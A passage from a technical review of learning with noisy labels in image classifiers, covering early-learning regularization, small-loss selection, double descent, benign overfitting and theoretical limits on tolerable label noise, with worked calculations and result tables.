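| Early Cutting+ | 95.8 | 95.5 | 75.6 | 75.4 |

The gap is wider on human labels. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) lists results for nine methods on CIFAR-100 images labeled by crowd workers. ELR+ is seventh with 66.7% accuracy, and the best method reaches 72.3%. The exception is class-dependent noise. Plain ELR still has the highest accuracy, 73.7%, on CIFAR-100 with 40% of this noise in a comparison in *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* (March 2026).

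These rankings are less reliable than they look, because researchers mostly copy ELR's old results instead of running it again, and sometimes copy them wrongly. The 2026 comparison lists ELR's results for 40% and 60% symmetric noise under 20% and 40%, which understates its accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 40% noise by 8 points. *ChronoSelect* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that tracks each example's predictions over four stages of training. It lists ELR+ at 73.7% on CIFAR-100 with 40% class-dependent noise, but that is the result for plain ELR. ELR+ originally reached 76.5%, slightly above ChronoSelect's 76.3%.

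Other methods also use parts of ELR. *Noise-Adaptive Regularization for Robust Multi-Label Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2026) adapts ELR's loss to satellite images that carry several labels each, and *DELTA* (2025) uses ELR's gradient correction to train image generators on wrongly labeled pictures.

### Selecting examples by their loss

Small-loss selection trains only on the examples with the lowest losses, treating them as correctly labeled. It relies on the early phase, when the network still predicts the true class for most mislabeled examples and their loss is therefore high. The mislabeled example from the gradient calculation has a loss of −log 0.2 = 1.61, but with the correct label its loss would be −log 0.7 = 0.36.

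A network that trains only on the examples it gives the lowest loss can reinforce its own errors. If it selects a mislabeled example, it trains on it, the example's loss falls, and the network is more likely to select it again. Co-teaching, which Bo Han and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains two networks to weaken this loop. In each batch, each network picks the examples with the smallest loss, and the other network trains on them. With an assumed noise rate of 40% and a batch of 128 images, each would pass on the 77 with the lowest loss. The two networks start from different random parameters, so they make somewhat different errors.

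Co-teaching needs an estimate of the noise rate to decide how many examples to drop. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which applies co-teaching to astronomical detections, had to base this estimate on the amount of noise the researchers had added themselves. Liu and colleagues also point out that the network already handles the selected examples well, so they produce small gradients and slow learning, and they may not be varied enough to teach the network much about new data.

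DivideMix, by Junnan Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), uses the data to estimate which labels are likely to be wrong. It fits two bell curves to the losses of all training examples, one for the low-loss group and one for the high-loss group, and calculates how likely each example is to belong to the low-loss group. It trains two networks, and each divides the data for the other, as in Co-teaching. The method keeps the high-loss images but discards their labels, and the two networks together guess new ones for semi-supervised training.

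Keeping the images whose labels look wrong makes a big difference to accuracy. In tests reported in *Jump-teaching* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, ordinary training reached 62.4%. Co-teaching, which discards those images, reached 67.3%, and DivideMix, which keeps them without their labels, reached 94.4%. But DivideMix is slow. Liu and colleagues found that training on CIFAR-10 took 5.4 hours with DivideMix, 2.3 with ELR+ and 1.1 with ELR on the same type of graphics processor.

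Selecting examples by loss also becomes less reliable once the network has fitted the wrong labels, because their losses are then small too. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) measured how well the loss identified correctly labeled images in CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise. At one threshold, the F-score, which combines the fraction of selected labels that are correct with the fraction of correct labels that are selected, fell from 0.49 at epoch 10 to 0.29 at epoch 60. These methods therefore have to select examples early or use their selections to keep the network from memorizing wrong labels afterward.

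### Restricting parameters and absorbing the noise

*Robust Early-Learning* (Xia et al., 2021) sorts the network's parameters instead of the training examples. At each step, it multiplies every parameter's value by its gradient and treats the parameters with the largest products as the ones that carry the general pattern. These parameters train normally. The others get no updates from the labels and only shrink toward zero, so they have little chance to memorize exceptions to that pattern. The share of parameters that train normally equals the estimated share of correct labels, so this method also needs the noise rate.

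Its results depend heavily on the dataset. In the comparison by Ji and colleagues, it scored 86.4% on a set of food photographs, against 78.9% for Co-teaching. It was about a point behind Co-teaching on Clothing1M (66.6% against 67.9%) and on photographs collected from web searches (62.8% against 63.6%). Both Clothing1M figures are below the 69.1% that Liu and colleagues list for plain cross-entropy with the same type of network, so training settings probably explain some of the differences between such tables.

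In *Robust Training under Label Noise by Over-parameterization*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) give each training example its own variable s, add it to the network's predicted probabilities p, and compare the label with p + s instead of p. For the mislabeled example with true class 1 and label 2, if s = (−1, 1, 0), the network could predict class 1 with certainty and p + s would still equal the label. The example would then stop changing the network's weights.

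The added variables could also absorb correct labels, or stay at zero while the network memorizes. To prevent both, Liu, Zhu and colleagues build s from squares, u² for the class on the label and −v² for the others, and start u and v at around 10⁻⁸. The gradient for u is proportional to u, so u grows exponentially from this tiny value and reaches a noticeable size only if the error is large and lasts a long time. For a typical correct label, the network removes the error before that happens. For a mislabeled example, the error persists while the network follows the general pattern, and s grows to account for it before the network memorizes the label.

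They proved for a linear model that this separates the errors from the signal exactly if

k²r < N/(4μ)

where N is the number of examples, k the number of wrong labels, r the number of independent patterns that the model can fit, and μ a number that is at least 1 and grows when a few examples dominate those patterns. The condition is very strict. With 50,000 examples, r = 10 and μ = 1, it allows at most 35 wrong labels. The method works far beyond this range in practice. On CIFAR-10 it reached 93.2% at 20% symmetric noise and 86.8% at 60%, compared with 91.2% and 86.1% for ELR, and it took 1.0 hours to train, compared with 0.9 for cross-entropy. At 80% noise, ELR was ahead, 73.9% to 68.3%. Liu, Zhu and colleagues describe their noise as always changing the class, while the ELR figures come from random relabeling, so ELR's test may have been slightly easier.

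### Early mistakes become hard to undo

Each of these methods treats the network's early predictions as evidence of the correct labels. ELR averages them into its targets, selection methods use them to compute losses, and the variables of Liu, Zhu and colleagues grow where the early network disagrees with a label. If the early network is wrong about an example, the method preserves the error.

A calculation shows how this happens in ELR. Suppose there are two classes, the target has caught up with the output, and the network gives the class on the label a probability a. The coefficient for that class is then

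(a − 1) + λ(1 − 2a)/2

When λ is above 2, the example's push on the network changes direction at a = (λ − 2)/(2(λ − 1)), where a is the chance the network gives the label. With λ = 3, the example pushes the network toward the label if a is above 25% and away from it if a is below 25%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the label is correct. If the network is 90% sure that a correctly labeled hairless cat is a dog, ELR makes it more sure, and the correct label can no longer change its answer without help from similar examples. With λ = 7, the value used for CIFAR-100, ELR overrides any label the network gives less than a 42% chance.

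In this two-class case, when λ is 2 or below, an example always pushes the model toward its label, even if the label is wrong. Yet with λ = 1, ELR did ten points better than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 with 40% class-dependent noise. Much of that benefit must come from the stronger gradients of correctly labeled examples.

Wrong labels that a network learns early reduce test accuracy more than those it learns later. Yuan and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise and recorded when it learned each of the 20,000 wrong labels, counting a label as learned once the network had predicted it in two consecutive epochs. They then divided the wrong labels into five groups of 4,000, from earliest to latest, and trained new networks on the 30,000 correctly labeled images plus one group. About 12% of the labels in each new training set were wrong, but the networks trained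 on the earliest-learned errors had clearly the lowest test accuracy.

The wrong labels a network learns early are often plausible. One such label was "ship", for an image of an airplane in front of a large expanse of sea. In a run with 20% noise, Yuan and colleagues measured how far each mislabeled image was from the centers of its true class and its labeled class in the network's internal representation. Of the images whose wrong labels were learned early, 54% were closer to the labeled class, compared with 5% of the other mislabeled images. A network first trained on only the correct labels still learned these wrong labels fastest, so the effect did not depend only on the starting parameters. Errors that follow a pattern across many images would be even harder to catch.

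Selection methods keep many such labels. In the same study, the data had 40% instance-dependent noise. Among the 60% of examples whose losses looked most reliable, 11% had wrong labels. Among the examples that the network learned earliest, 12.5% had wrong labels.

Jump-teaching tries to reduce a network's dependence on its early predictions by training it on examples that it selected in an earlier epoch, so a wrong choice doesn't immediately reinforce itself. It uses one network because Ji and colleagues found that two networks trained side by side choose very similar examples, while a single network's choices differ more from one epoch to another. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, delayed selection raised the accuracy of small-loss selection from 59.9% to 69.3%. The full method, which combines delayed selection with a new rule based on how unevenly an example's loss is spread over several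 learned features, reached 92.2%. Adding delayed selection to DivideMix helped mainly under extreme noise, raising accuracy from 75.4% to 77.7% at 90% noise but only from 94.4% to 94.6% at 50%.

Early Cutting, a method from Yuan and colleagues, first selects the examples that the network learned soonest. At the epoch when overfitting begins, it removes any selected example for which the network now confidently predicts a different label and small changes to the image barely affect the loss. It then repeats the selection and finally trains a new network from scratch on the remaining examples. In a test with 40% instance-dependent noise, this check removed 300 additional examples, of which 91% were mislabeled, and accuracy rose from 83.1% to 84.3%. About 12% of the selected labels were still wrong, so the check catches only a small part of the wrong labels. Yuan and colleagues also warn that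 with heavy noise or very unequal class sizes, it could remove correctly labeled examples of rare classes.

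## Does memorizing wrong labels always hurt?

Memorizing wrong labels usually makes a network less accurate on new examples, but the loss ranges from severe to almost nothing. In the standard account, test error (error on new examples) falls while the network learns shared patterns, then rises while it memorizes the wrong labels. Baygorrea and Gomes's digit networks closely matched this account. In other experiments, test error falls again after rising, and in some large, deep networks it hardly rises.

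### Test error that falls twice

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained image networks for up to 4,000 epochs, far longer than in most label-noise experiments. They gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images a random wrong label and varied the width of an 18-layer network.

- Small networks, which could not fit all the labels, improved throughout training.
- Medium-sized networks, which could only just fit them, improved and then got worse, so it was best to stop early.
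- Large networks improved, got worse around the time they fitted nearly all the labels, and then improved again.

The last pattern is epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises, and then falls again during training. With 10% label noise, test error at the end of training could be lower than at the first minimum. Without added label noise, the same kind of network showed no double descent on CIFAR-10.

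To explain the pattern, Nakkiran and colleagues define a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no errors. Longer training raises this number. They expect the network to do poorly on new examples when the number is close to the size of the training set, because there is then essentially only one way to fit all the labels, and fitting the wrong ones distorts the network everywhere. A network that could fit many more examples than it is given can fit the labels in many ways, and gradient descent may find one that fits the wrong labels and still does well on new examples. Theory supports this reasoning for linear models, but for deep networks it is an intuition.

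They concluded that early stopping helps only in a fairly narrow range of model sizes. The noise rate matters too, according to *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021). In the widest networks tested, test error was lowest at the end of training when the noise rate was between 2.5% and about 5%. At 10%, test error was lower at its first minimum than at its second, so stopping early was better again.

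Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, have a different explanation. They argue that parts of a network learn at different speeds, and that each part has its own best time to stop. For a linear model with independent features, they showed that each feature adds approximately this much to the test error after t steps:

S(1 − r)^(2t) + N(1 − (1 − r)^t)²

S is the error the feature causes before the model has learned it, r is the share of it that the model learns per step, and N is the error that label noise causes once the model has fitted the feature completely. The first term falls and the second rises, so each feature produces a U-shaped curve. In one of their examples, S is 2.25 for both of two features, but the model learns one 44 times as fast as the other, with r = 0.05 and r = 0.001125. If N is 2 for both, the errors are:

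| Step | Error from the fast feature | Error from the slow feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 15 | 1.06 | 2.18 | 3.23 |
| 77 | 1.92 | 1.91 | 3.83 |
| 670 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 3.06 |
| Much later | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The total error falls twice because the model is still learning the slow feature after it has overfitted the fast one. If the model took steps 44 times as large for the slow feature, both errors would reach their minimum at step 15, and the total error at that step would be only 2.12.

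Heckel and Yilmaz found the same mechanism in a five-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% random label noise, where the output layer learned faster than the layers before it. Training the output layer with smaller steps removed the double descent and lowered the best test error. In an 18-layer network, using smaller steps for the later half of the layers also removed the double descent. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' finding that layers near the output deteriorate first. On this account, the second fall in test error comes from slow parts of the network that are still improving, while the noise memorized by the fast parts continues to do harm.

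Some of the harm may be limited to the output layer. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a new output layer, called a linear probe, on the internal features of networks trained with noisy labels. Measured against the correct labels, the probe was more accurate than the network itself on both training and test examples. Researchers have also recovered the correct rule from networks trained on arithmetic with 80% of the labels wrong.

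Double descent seldom matters to people who stop training early. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that this may be why double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

### Where a model can hide the noise

A model can fit every noisy label and still predict well if it stores the errors in directions that hardly affect its predictions on new inputs. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when this happens in models that predict a number as a weighted sum of the inputs. With more weights than examples, many sets of weights fit all the labels exactly. They studied the set with the smallest sum of squares, which gradient descent finds when it starts from zero.

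Suppose there are 1,000 training examples. Each has 10 coordinates with variance 1, which determine the true answer, and 100,000 coordinates with variance 0.0001, which don't. Across the small coordinates, each example has its own random pattern, almost at right angles to all the others. To fit the error in one label, the model can add a multiple of that example's pattern to its weights, which changes its prediction for that example by the full error. A new input has an unrelated pattern, so its prediction changes by only about 1/√100,000, or 1/316, of the error. The changes from the 1,000 examples are equally likely to be positive or negative, so they partly cancel and add up to about √1,000/316, or 10%, of a typical label error. The variance they add to the prediction is therefore about 1% of the variance of the label noise. With 10,000 small coordinates, the added variance would be about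 10%.

Bartlett and colleagues proved that, up to constant factors, the label noise adds

σ²(k/n + n/R)

to the expected squared error. Here σ² is the variance of the noise, n is the number of examples and k is the number of important directions. R is the effective number of remaining directions, which is the square of the sum of their variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. In the example, R is 100,000 and both terms are 0.01. The total variance of the inputs must also be small compared with n, or the model will distort the true pattern as well.

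They call overfitting benign when all these quantities go to zero as n grows. This requires many more directions than examples, and the variances must follow the right pattern across directions. If the inputs have infinitely many dimensions and the variance in the k-th direction is proportional to 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)), overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. Many more variance patterns make overfitting benign when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than n.

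Later work has mostly narrowed the claim. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) argues that we should not generally expect benign overfitting even in linear regression, because it typically fails when the true relationship isn't linear. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that when the model minimizes a different measure of weight size, benign overfitting can also depend on whether the inputs are Gaussian.

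*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) adds a middle category, tempered overfitting, in which the extra error settles at a constant level as the data increase, rather than vanishing or growing without limit. In an experiment in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023), a three-layer network's clean test error was almost proportional to the noise rate. The paper also proves that, for simpler networks, overfitting gradually becomes benign as the number of input dimensions increases.

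All these models memorize the same amount. According to *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), any model that fits every label has to store all the information in the noise, which is about 3,600 bits for the 5,000 cats with 20% wrong labels. The models differ in how much of this noise appears in their predictions for new inputs.

### Rules and facts

Sometimes a network should memorize exceptions. English speakers, for example, can form "jumped" from "jump" by a rule, but they have to memorize irregular forms such as "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a learner that has to both learn a rule and memorize exceptions.

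In their model, each input is a random vector of d numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows a rule, the sign of a fixed weighted sum of those numbers. Otherwise a coin toss decides the label, and the example is called a "fact". A coin toss matches the rule half the time, so the noise rate is ε/2, half the random-label fraction, as in Liu and colleagues' linear classifier. The learner is not told which labels are facts. Its two measures of success are the error on new inputs, judged by the rule, and the memorization error, which is the share of random training labels it fails to reproduce.

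A linear classifier cannot both memorize random labels and classify new examples well, but kernel methods can if the kernel is suitable. With 10% random labels and about 2.2 examples per dimension, the best kernel method with a squared-error loss had a test error of 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method of any kind. One kernel geometry achieves the 20.8% error while reproducing every random label. Kernel methods fall behind as the number of examples per dimension, n/d, grows, because their error shrinks as 1/√(n/d) while that of the best possible method shrinks as 1/(n/d).

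Farné and colleagues also tested this on CIFAR-10. Correctly labeled cats and dogs served as the rule, and 1,228 randomly labeled automobiles served as the facts. They trained networks on all 6,144 images, froze every layer except the output layer, and recalculated that layer with different penalties on large weights. With an untrained network's random features, the output layer that did best on new cats and dogs failed to reproduce a substantial share of the automobiles' labels. With a trained four-layer network's features, the output layer that did best on new cats and dogs still reproduced all of them.

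### Networks that do best after memorizing everything

In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) followed the same kind of task through training. Their training set had 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, plus 1,400 automobiles, each labeled "cat" or "dog" at random. They measured test error on 2,000 new cats and dogs.

They compared six kinds of network: one with fixed random features and a trainable output layer, fully trainable networks with two, four and six layers, and two deeper residual networks, which have connections that skip over layers. They built each in three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 trainable parameters per training example, or roughly 7,000, 70,000 and 700,000 in total. The trainable networks ran for 1,500 epochs with a squared-error loss and a constant learning rate. The curves average about 30 runs with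 different random starts.

The fixed-feature network and the smaller or shallower trainable ones followed the standard picture, with test error eventually rising as they fitted the automobiles' labels. In the larger, deeper networks, this rise almost disappeared. Their test error was lowest only after they had fitted every random label, and stopping earlier did not visibly help. Fitting a label here means predicting the assigned class, which is easier than matching the label's numerical value exactly. The training loss was still above zero and falling when the runs ended.

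Boncoraglio and Zdeborová then changed the conditions to see whether the result depended on them.

| What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss, randomly cropped and mirrored images, a learning rate that rises and then falls, 2.7 million parameters | All five deep networks reached a nearly constant test error with every random label fitted, in runs of 1,000 to 2,000 epochs |
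| Optimizer, learning rate and batch size | The largest deep networks still had the smallest gap between final and lowest test error |
| Training sets of 1,536 to 9,216 images | The level of test error changed, but it stayed close to its lowest value |
| Random-label fractions up to 80% | Test error again changed in level, with no large late rise |
| Random labels on cats and dogs instead of automobiles | The deeper networks deteriorated less than the shallow ones, but with squared-error loss some still had a visible gap |

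The gap between the final and lowest test error slightly overstates the benefit of early stopping. Test error fluctuates from epoch to epoch, so its lowest recorded value is partly luck, and the gap would be above zero even if the underlying error stayed constant.

### A threshold for early stopping

To find out whether training to the end can really be the best choice, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analyzed gradient descent with a fixed kernel on the rules-and-facts model. They considered kernels that depend only on the inner product of two inputs, k(x, x′) = σ(x·x′/d), where σ is a smooth function. In high dimensions, two different random inputs are almost at right angles, so x·x′/d is close to 0. For an input compared with itself, it is 1. Only two numbers then matter:

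- μ₁² = σ′(0), the strength of the kernel's linear part, which picks up the rule from similarities between inputs.
- μ⋆² = σ(1) − σ(0) − σ′(0), the strength of the higher-order part, which makes each input more similar to itself but hardly affects its similarity to any other input.

The higher-order part lets the model fit one training label with almost no effect on its predictions for new inputs, much like the 100,000 small coordinates in the regression example.

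It also works like a built-in penalty on large weights. Along each eigenvector of the matrix of inner products between training inputs, the fully trained model learns a fraction s/(s + b) of what linear regression without a penalty would learn, where s is the eigenvalue and b = (μ⋆/μ₁)². Ridge regression's explicit penalty on large weights adds to b. If b is too small without a ridge penalty, the fully trained model fits too much noise along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, and early stopping helps. If b is already large enough, early stopping only keeps the model from learning part of the rule.

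The best value of b depends only on the fraction of random labels ε. It is π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1, which grows with ε because noisier labels call for a stronger penalty. In terms of the ratio μ₁/μ⋆, the threshold is

c(ε) = [π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2)

| Fraction of random labels ε | Threshold c(ε) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.03 |
| 20% | 0.83 |
| 40% | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.16 |

There are three regimes:

- If μ₁/μ⋆ is above c(ε), test error falls and later rises, so the best time to stop is before all the labels are fitted.
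- If μ₁/μ⋆ is below c(ε), test error falls until the end of training, but it ends up higher than with the best kernel.
- If μ₁/μ⋆ equals c(ε), test error falls until the end, and the final model has the lowest error of any kernel in the family at any time in training.

When μ₁/μ⋆ = c(ε), fitting every random label is therefore better than stopping any of these kernels early. The proof covers the limit in which the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow together. The threshold doesn't depend on their ratio or on the size of the starting weights. It also holds when some input directions vary more than others, as long as the rule isn't aligned with particular directions.

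Being above the threshold may do little harm. For a kernel with μ₁/μ⋆ = 0.73, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová calculated that early stopping brings no benefit when up to 26% of labels are random. Above that, the contours in their plot mark benefits of 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. The choice of kernel can matter much more. When they ran kernel methods on the cats, dogs and automobiles, some kernels lost little or nothing by training to the end, but their final test errors differed substantially.

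For a common kernel, that of a very wide two-layer network with a fixed random first layer and the standard ReLU activation, the formulas of Farné and colleagues give a ratio of 1.66. The threshold is at most 1.32, its value when there are no random labels, so in this model the network benefits from early stopping at any noise rate. This is consistent with the late rise in test error of the fixed-feature networks in the experiments.

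### Why do other networks get worse?

These results seem to conflict with the usual experiments, in which networks trained on CIFAR-10 with about 40% of the labels flipped lose much of their accuracy as they memorize the wrong labels. The two sets of experiments differ in several ways, but some of these differences can't explain the conflict.

The loss function probably doesn't explain the difference. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's deep networks stayed accurate with both squared-error and cross-entropy loss. Nakkiran and colleagues also used cross-entropy, with similar cropping and mirroring, but their test error still rose at 20% label noise.

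Using only two classes doesn't always prevent the drop in accuracy either. Lin and Bradic's network for the same two classes, CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, lost accuracy late in training at a noise rate of 20%.

Data size is harder to rule out. The full CIFAR-10 training set is more than five times as large as the largest one Boncoraglio and Zdeborová tried. The number of parameters per image may matter more than the number of images. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) reports that an 18-layer network overfitted CIFAR-10 without harm. A 50-layer network on ImageNet, with only about ten parameters per image, performed best in the middle of training. But an 18-layer network with roughly ten million parameters has about 200 per CIFAR-10 image, and test error rose in networks of this kind too when Nakkiran and colleagues added label noise.

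The most important difference is probably which images get the random labels. Automobiles look very different from cats and dogs, so a network can learn arbitrary labels for them without changing its answers for the animals. This also applies to the runs with 80% random labels, because all the random labels were on automobiles and every cat and dog label was correct. In the control with random labels on cats and dogs, 1,400 of the 7,000 labels were random and about half of those were right by chance, so only about 10% of the labels were wrong.

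The experiments roughly agree at that rate, since Nakkiran and colleagues also found that large networks could do best at the end of training with 10% noise. A calculation suggests why higher rates could be so much worse. Suppose a network that has memorized everything classifies a new image by a majority vote of the five most similar training images, all of the same true class, in a two-class problem. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, the vote is wrong 0.9% of the time. With 20% wrong labels, it is wrong 5.8% of the time, and with 40%, 32% of the time. Real networks don't vote like this, and with ten classes random errors would spread over nine wrong answers and do less damage. Still, a network that averages over similar examples can lose very little accuracy when there is a little noise and fail badly when there is a lot.

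The noise rate can't be the whole explanation, because in the same control, with the same 10% of wrong labels, the shallow and fixed-feature networks deteriorated more than the deep ones. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová don't know why depth and size help. Their kernel theory shows that training to the end can be best, but it doesn't show that deep networks learn features with the right balance between fitting the rule and memorizing the exceptions. The theories of Han and colleagues and of Montanari and Urbani do follow networks as they learn features. They predict that late training does harm, but they cover only two-layer networks. A direct test would be to mislabel 40% of the cats and dogs themselves and train the same deep networks to the end.

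## How much random label noise can be tolerated?

With enough data, a classifier can learn the right answers under symmetric noise at any rate below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. For ten classes, that limit is 90%. Under pair-flip noise, the limit is 50%. The amount of data needed grows very quickly near these limits, so networks trained from scratch on a dataset of ordinary size lose much of their accuracy well before reaching them.

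### Where the true label loses its lead

With symmetric noise at rate ε, the true label is more common than any single wrong label as long as

1 − ε > ε/(K − 1)

which rearranges to ε < (K − 1)/K. The limit is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred, because with more classes the errors spread more thinly. Under pair-flip noise all the errors in a class fall on one other class, so the true label leads only while 1 − ε > ε, however many classes there are.

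Some images have no certain class. If an input belongs to a class with probability p, symmetric noise gives it that class's label with probability

q = ε/(K − 1) + (1 − εK/(K − 1)) p

Below the limit, the factor in front of p is positive, so the most likely class is still the most likely label. Pair-flip noise can make the wrong label more common even at a rate far below 50%. For example, if a blurred photograph shows a cat with probability 55% and a dog with probability 45%, and 20% of cats are labeled "dog" and 20% of dogs "fox", the photograph is labeled "cat" 44% of the time and "dog" 47% of the time. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, proved that only symmetric noise, whose rate may vary from one input to another, keeps the most likely class the most likely label for every possible dataset. When each input has exactly one correct class, noise can be tolerated as long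 as the true label remains the most common one for that input.

### What unlimited data would achieve

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about classifiers that estimate the probability of each noisy label and pick the class with the highest estimate. The estimates must be L1-consistent, meaning that the gaps between estimated and actual probabilities, added up over the classes and averaged over inputs, go to zero as the training set grows. If ε is below (K − 1)/K, the classifier's error on correct labels then approaches the lowest error that any classifier could have. This doesn't require knowing the noise rate, because q rises with p, so both rank the classes in the same order.

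Consistency is a strong assumption. For a clear cat photograph at 80% noise with ten classes, the network's output has to approach 20% for "cat" and 8.9% for each other class. A network that has memorized its training labels usually gives one class nearly 100%, even on new images, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Theorists have proved consistency for some networks with fewer parameters than examples, and for some overparameterized ones with a suitable choice of starting weights, step size and stopping time.

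Priebe and colleagues also stopped training their small convolutional networks early, after 3 epochs on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell slowly until the noise rate neared 90%, or 50% under pair-flip noise, and they conclude that symmetric noise needs no countermeasures. But at 80% noise, Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST networks performed best after about 3 epochs, before they memorized the wrong labels, so the short training probably explains much of the noise tolerance that Priebe and colleagues found.

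Several papers describe the usual cross-entropy loss as sensitive to label noise, but *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves that it tolerates symmetric noise up to the same (K − 1)/K. Both claims can be right, because the proof concerns the function that training is meant to find, while the other papers report what networks do after fitting a finite set of labels.

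### The price in data

The closer the noise rate comes to the limit, the smaller the true label's lead and the more examples a learner needs to detect it. For two classes, Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, presents a theorem by Angluin and Laird about a learner that picks, from a finite list of H candidate classifiers, the one that disagrees least with the noisy labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true error is below a if the number of examples is at least

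2 ln(2H/δ) / (a²(1 − 2ε)²)

The proof relies on estimating every candidate's disagreement rate closely enough that chance cannot make a bad candidate look better than the right one. Noise at rate ε multiplies the differences between candidates by 1 − 2ε, and halving a difference quadruples the number of examples needed to detect it. At a noise rate of 49%, the formula requires 2,500 times as many examples as it does without noise.

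Zhu and colleagues found the same dependence for any number of classes, with the true label's lead over each wrong label, 1 − εK/(K − 1), in place of 1 − 2ε. They also proved that no learning method can do much better in the worst case. For ten classes:

| Noise rate | Share of true labels | Share of each wrong label | Lead | Data needed, relative to no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 2.2% | 77.8 points | 1.7 times |
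| 40% | 60% | 4.4% | 55.6 points | 3.2 times |
| 60% | 40% | 6.7% | 33.3 points | 9 times |
| 80% | 20% | 8.9% | 11.1 points | 81 times |
| 89% | 11% | 9.9% | 1.1 points | 8,100 times |

### Diluting a clean dataset

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) ran the classic experiment near the limit of tolerable noise in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept every correctly labeled image and, for each one, added α more images from the same dataset with labels chosen at random from all the classes. They then trained ordinary networks on the mixture and tested them on clean data.

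| Dataset | Network | Random labels per clean label | Wrong labels in the mixture | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4-layer convolutional | 100 | 89.1% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 101-layer residual | 10 | 81.8% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 18-layer residual | 5 | 83.3% | 70% (true class among the top five guesses) |

With 100 random labels for each clean one, about 10 of the random labels are right by chance. Adding the clean label makes 11 correct labels in 101, or 10.9%, while each wrong class gets 10 in 101, or 9.9%. The correct label is only about one percentage point more common than each wrong one, but the network still classified nine in ten digits correctly. Network design mattered, since a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached only 40% accuracy.

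Memorization was difficult in this experiment because the added images were repeats. The same picture appeared about a hundred times with conflicting labels, and no network can fit them all. Rolnick and colleagues tested whether this mattered using 2,500 clean MNIST images, and found essentially the same accuracy whether they put the random labels on repeats or on other MNIST images. But the other 57,500 images allow at most 23 random labels per clean one, so the test is little evidence about what happens at a ratio of 100 to 1.

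### Why the clean labels decide

To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the convolutional network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Beyond these thresholds, more data hardly helped.

An averaging argument explains the proportion. Imagine a group of images so alike that the network gives them all the same answer, the most common label among them. The group has c clean labels and αc random ones. The clean labels put the true class ahead of any given rival by c. With ten classes, each random label adds one to the true class with probability 10% and one to the rival with probability 10%, so chance moves the lead up or down by a typical amount (one standard deviation) of √(0.2αc). The lead is safe when c is, say, three times as large as this, which requires

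c ≥ 1.8α

or 18 clean labels at 10 to 1 and 90 at 50 to 1. Five times the noise takes five times the clean labels, just as in the MNIST figures. (Across all the noise levels they tried, Rolnick and colleagues found growth slightly faster than proportional.) The whole training set has to grow faster still, from 22,000 examples to 510,000, because every clean label brings its noisy ones with it. That is a factor of 23, and the formula of Zhu and colleagues gives 21.5.

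The same averaging happens within each training step. With 100 randomly labeled examples for every clean one, a batch of 128 contains only one or two clean examples on average. Rolnick and colleagues conclude that noise reduces the effective batch size, because the gradients from the random labels largely cancel. In their tests on MNIST, networks trained with batches of 256 were more robust to noise than those trained with batches of 32. Lowering the learning rate also averages over more examples, and on CIFAR-10 the best learning rate fell as the noise increased.

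They also imitated an infinitely large batch by training on clean images with a loss that gives the true label a weight of 1/(1 + α) and spreads the rest evenly over all the classes. This loss has the average effect of the random labels without their chance variation. Accuracy did not fall as α grew. But the loss also leaves no individual wrong labels to memorize, so the experiment cannot separate the harm of noisy steps from the harm of memorization.

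Networks can tolerate label errors that are spread unevenly across the wrong classes. Using 20 random labels per clean one on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues made some wrong classes more likely than others, up to the point where the most common wrong label was as common as the true one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under even noise until the two were nearly tied. It made little difference whether the most common wrong class was one that networks easily confuse with the true one. About 86% of these labels were wrong, far above the 50% limit for pair-flip noise, so the limit depends on how much more common the true label is than the most common wrong label, not on the noise rate itself.

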